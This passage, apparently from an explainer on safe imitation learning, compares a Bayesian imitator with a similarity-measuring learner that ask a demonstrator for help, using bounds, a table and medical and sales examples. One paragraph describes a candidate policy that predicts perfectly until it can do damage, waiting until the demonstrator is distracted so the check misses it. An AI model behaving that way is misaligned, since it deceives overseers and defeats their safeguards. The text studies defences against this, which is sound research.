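This is discouraging for a rule that depends on unfamiliarity, but the tasks were episodic and the score was reward minus a penalty for help. An agent that asks for help at a random 5% of steps may score well and still have a 95% chance of acting alone in a fatal situation. Danesh and colleagues also trained a decision rule with access to the test environments and the more capable program. It did substantially better than the other methods in 10 environments, which suggests that better rules exist but that the simple ones they tested could not represent them.

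### Distances or a prior

The Bayesian imitator needs neither distances nor an encoding. Its guarantee depends on other things that are also hard to provide.

| | Bayesian imitator | Learner that measures similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | May act at random and use the whole history | Deterministic, uses only the current state |
| Candidate policies | A countable list with prior weights | A class of limited flexibility, with no prior weights |
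| Link between situations | Only through the candidates | Local generalization and exact distances |
| Environment | Any that responds the same way whoever acts | A fully observed MDP |
| It asks when | Plausible candidates disagree | No similar state supports the predicted action |
| Order of queries | $s^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The exponent in the Bayesian imitator's bound is lower than the other learner's even at n = 1, and it does not depend on the dimension. But in the travel agency example, this bound also becomes informative only after an astronomical number of steps.

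The two programs would often ask in different cases. Suppose a spot on an X-ray is much larger than any the doctor has judged, and every plausible candidate policy calls for a biopsy. The Bayesian imitator orders one without asking, which is right if the doctor's true policy is among those candidates. The other learner asks, because no similar patient is on its list. For a 3.1 mm spot, the plausible candidates may have different cutoffs, so the Bayesian imitator may ask. If the list contains a similar patient for whom the doctor made the predicted decision, the other learner acts without asking, since being wrong would do little harm.

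Measuring the distance between states also gives a different kind of protection against a candidate that predicts perfectly until it has a chance to do damage. A learner that does this can follow the candidate's prediction only if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state, so the added risk is at most Lε. This works only if the state encoding includes whatever makes the moment dangerous. If the candidate waits until the demonstrator is distracted and the state does not record the distraction, the learner may not detect anything unfamiliar.

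Plaut and colleagues' theorem for the learner that measures similarity does not cover a demonstrator who acts at random. If a sales representative varies her greetings at random, no deterministic policy in the class predicts her without error, and the best error bounds no longer apply. According to Plaut and colleagues, the usual bounds for that case, of order √T, are too weak for their last reduction.

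The guarantees also differ for rare disasters. In the example with n = 1 and a million steps, the learner's chance of being in a disastrous state at a given step can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 0.032. The probability of a disaster could therefore rise from one in a billion to 3%, the kind of increase that worried Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. If the demonstrator would never cause the disaster, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator will not cause it either as long as the true policy stays in the top set, but the bound for the first learner is still 0.032.
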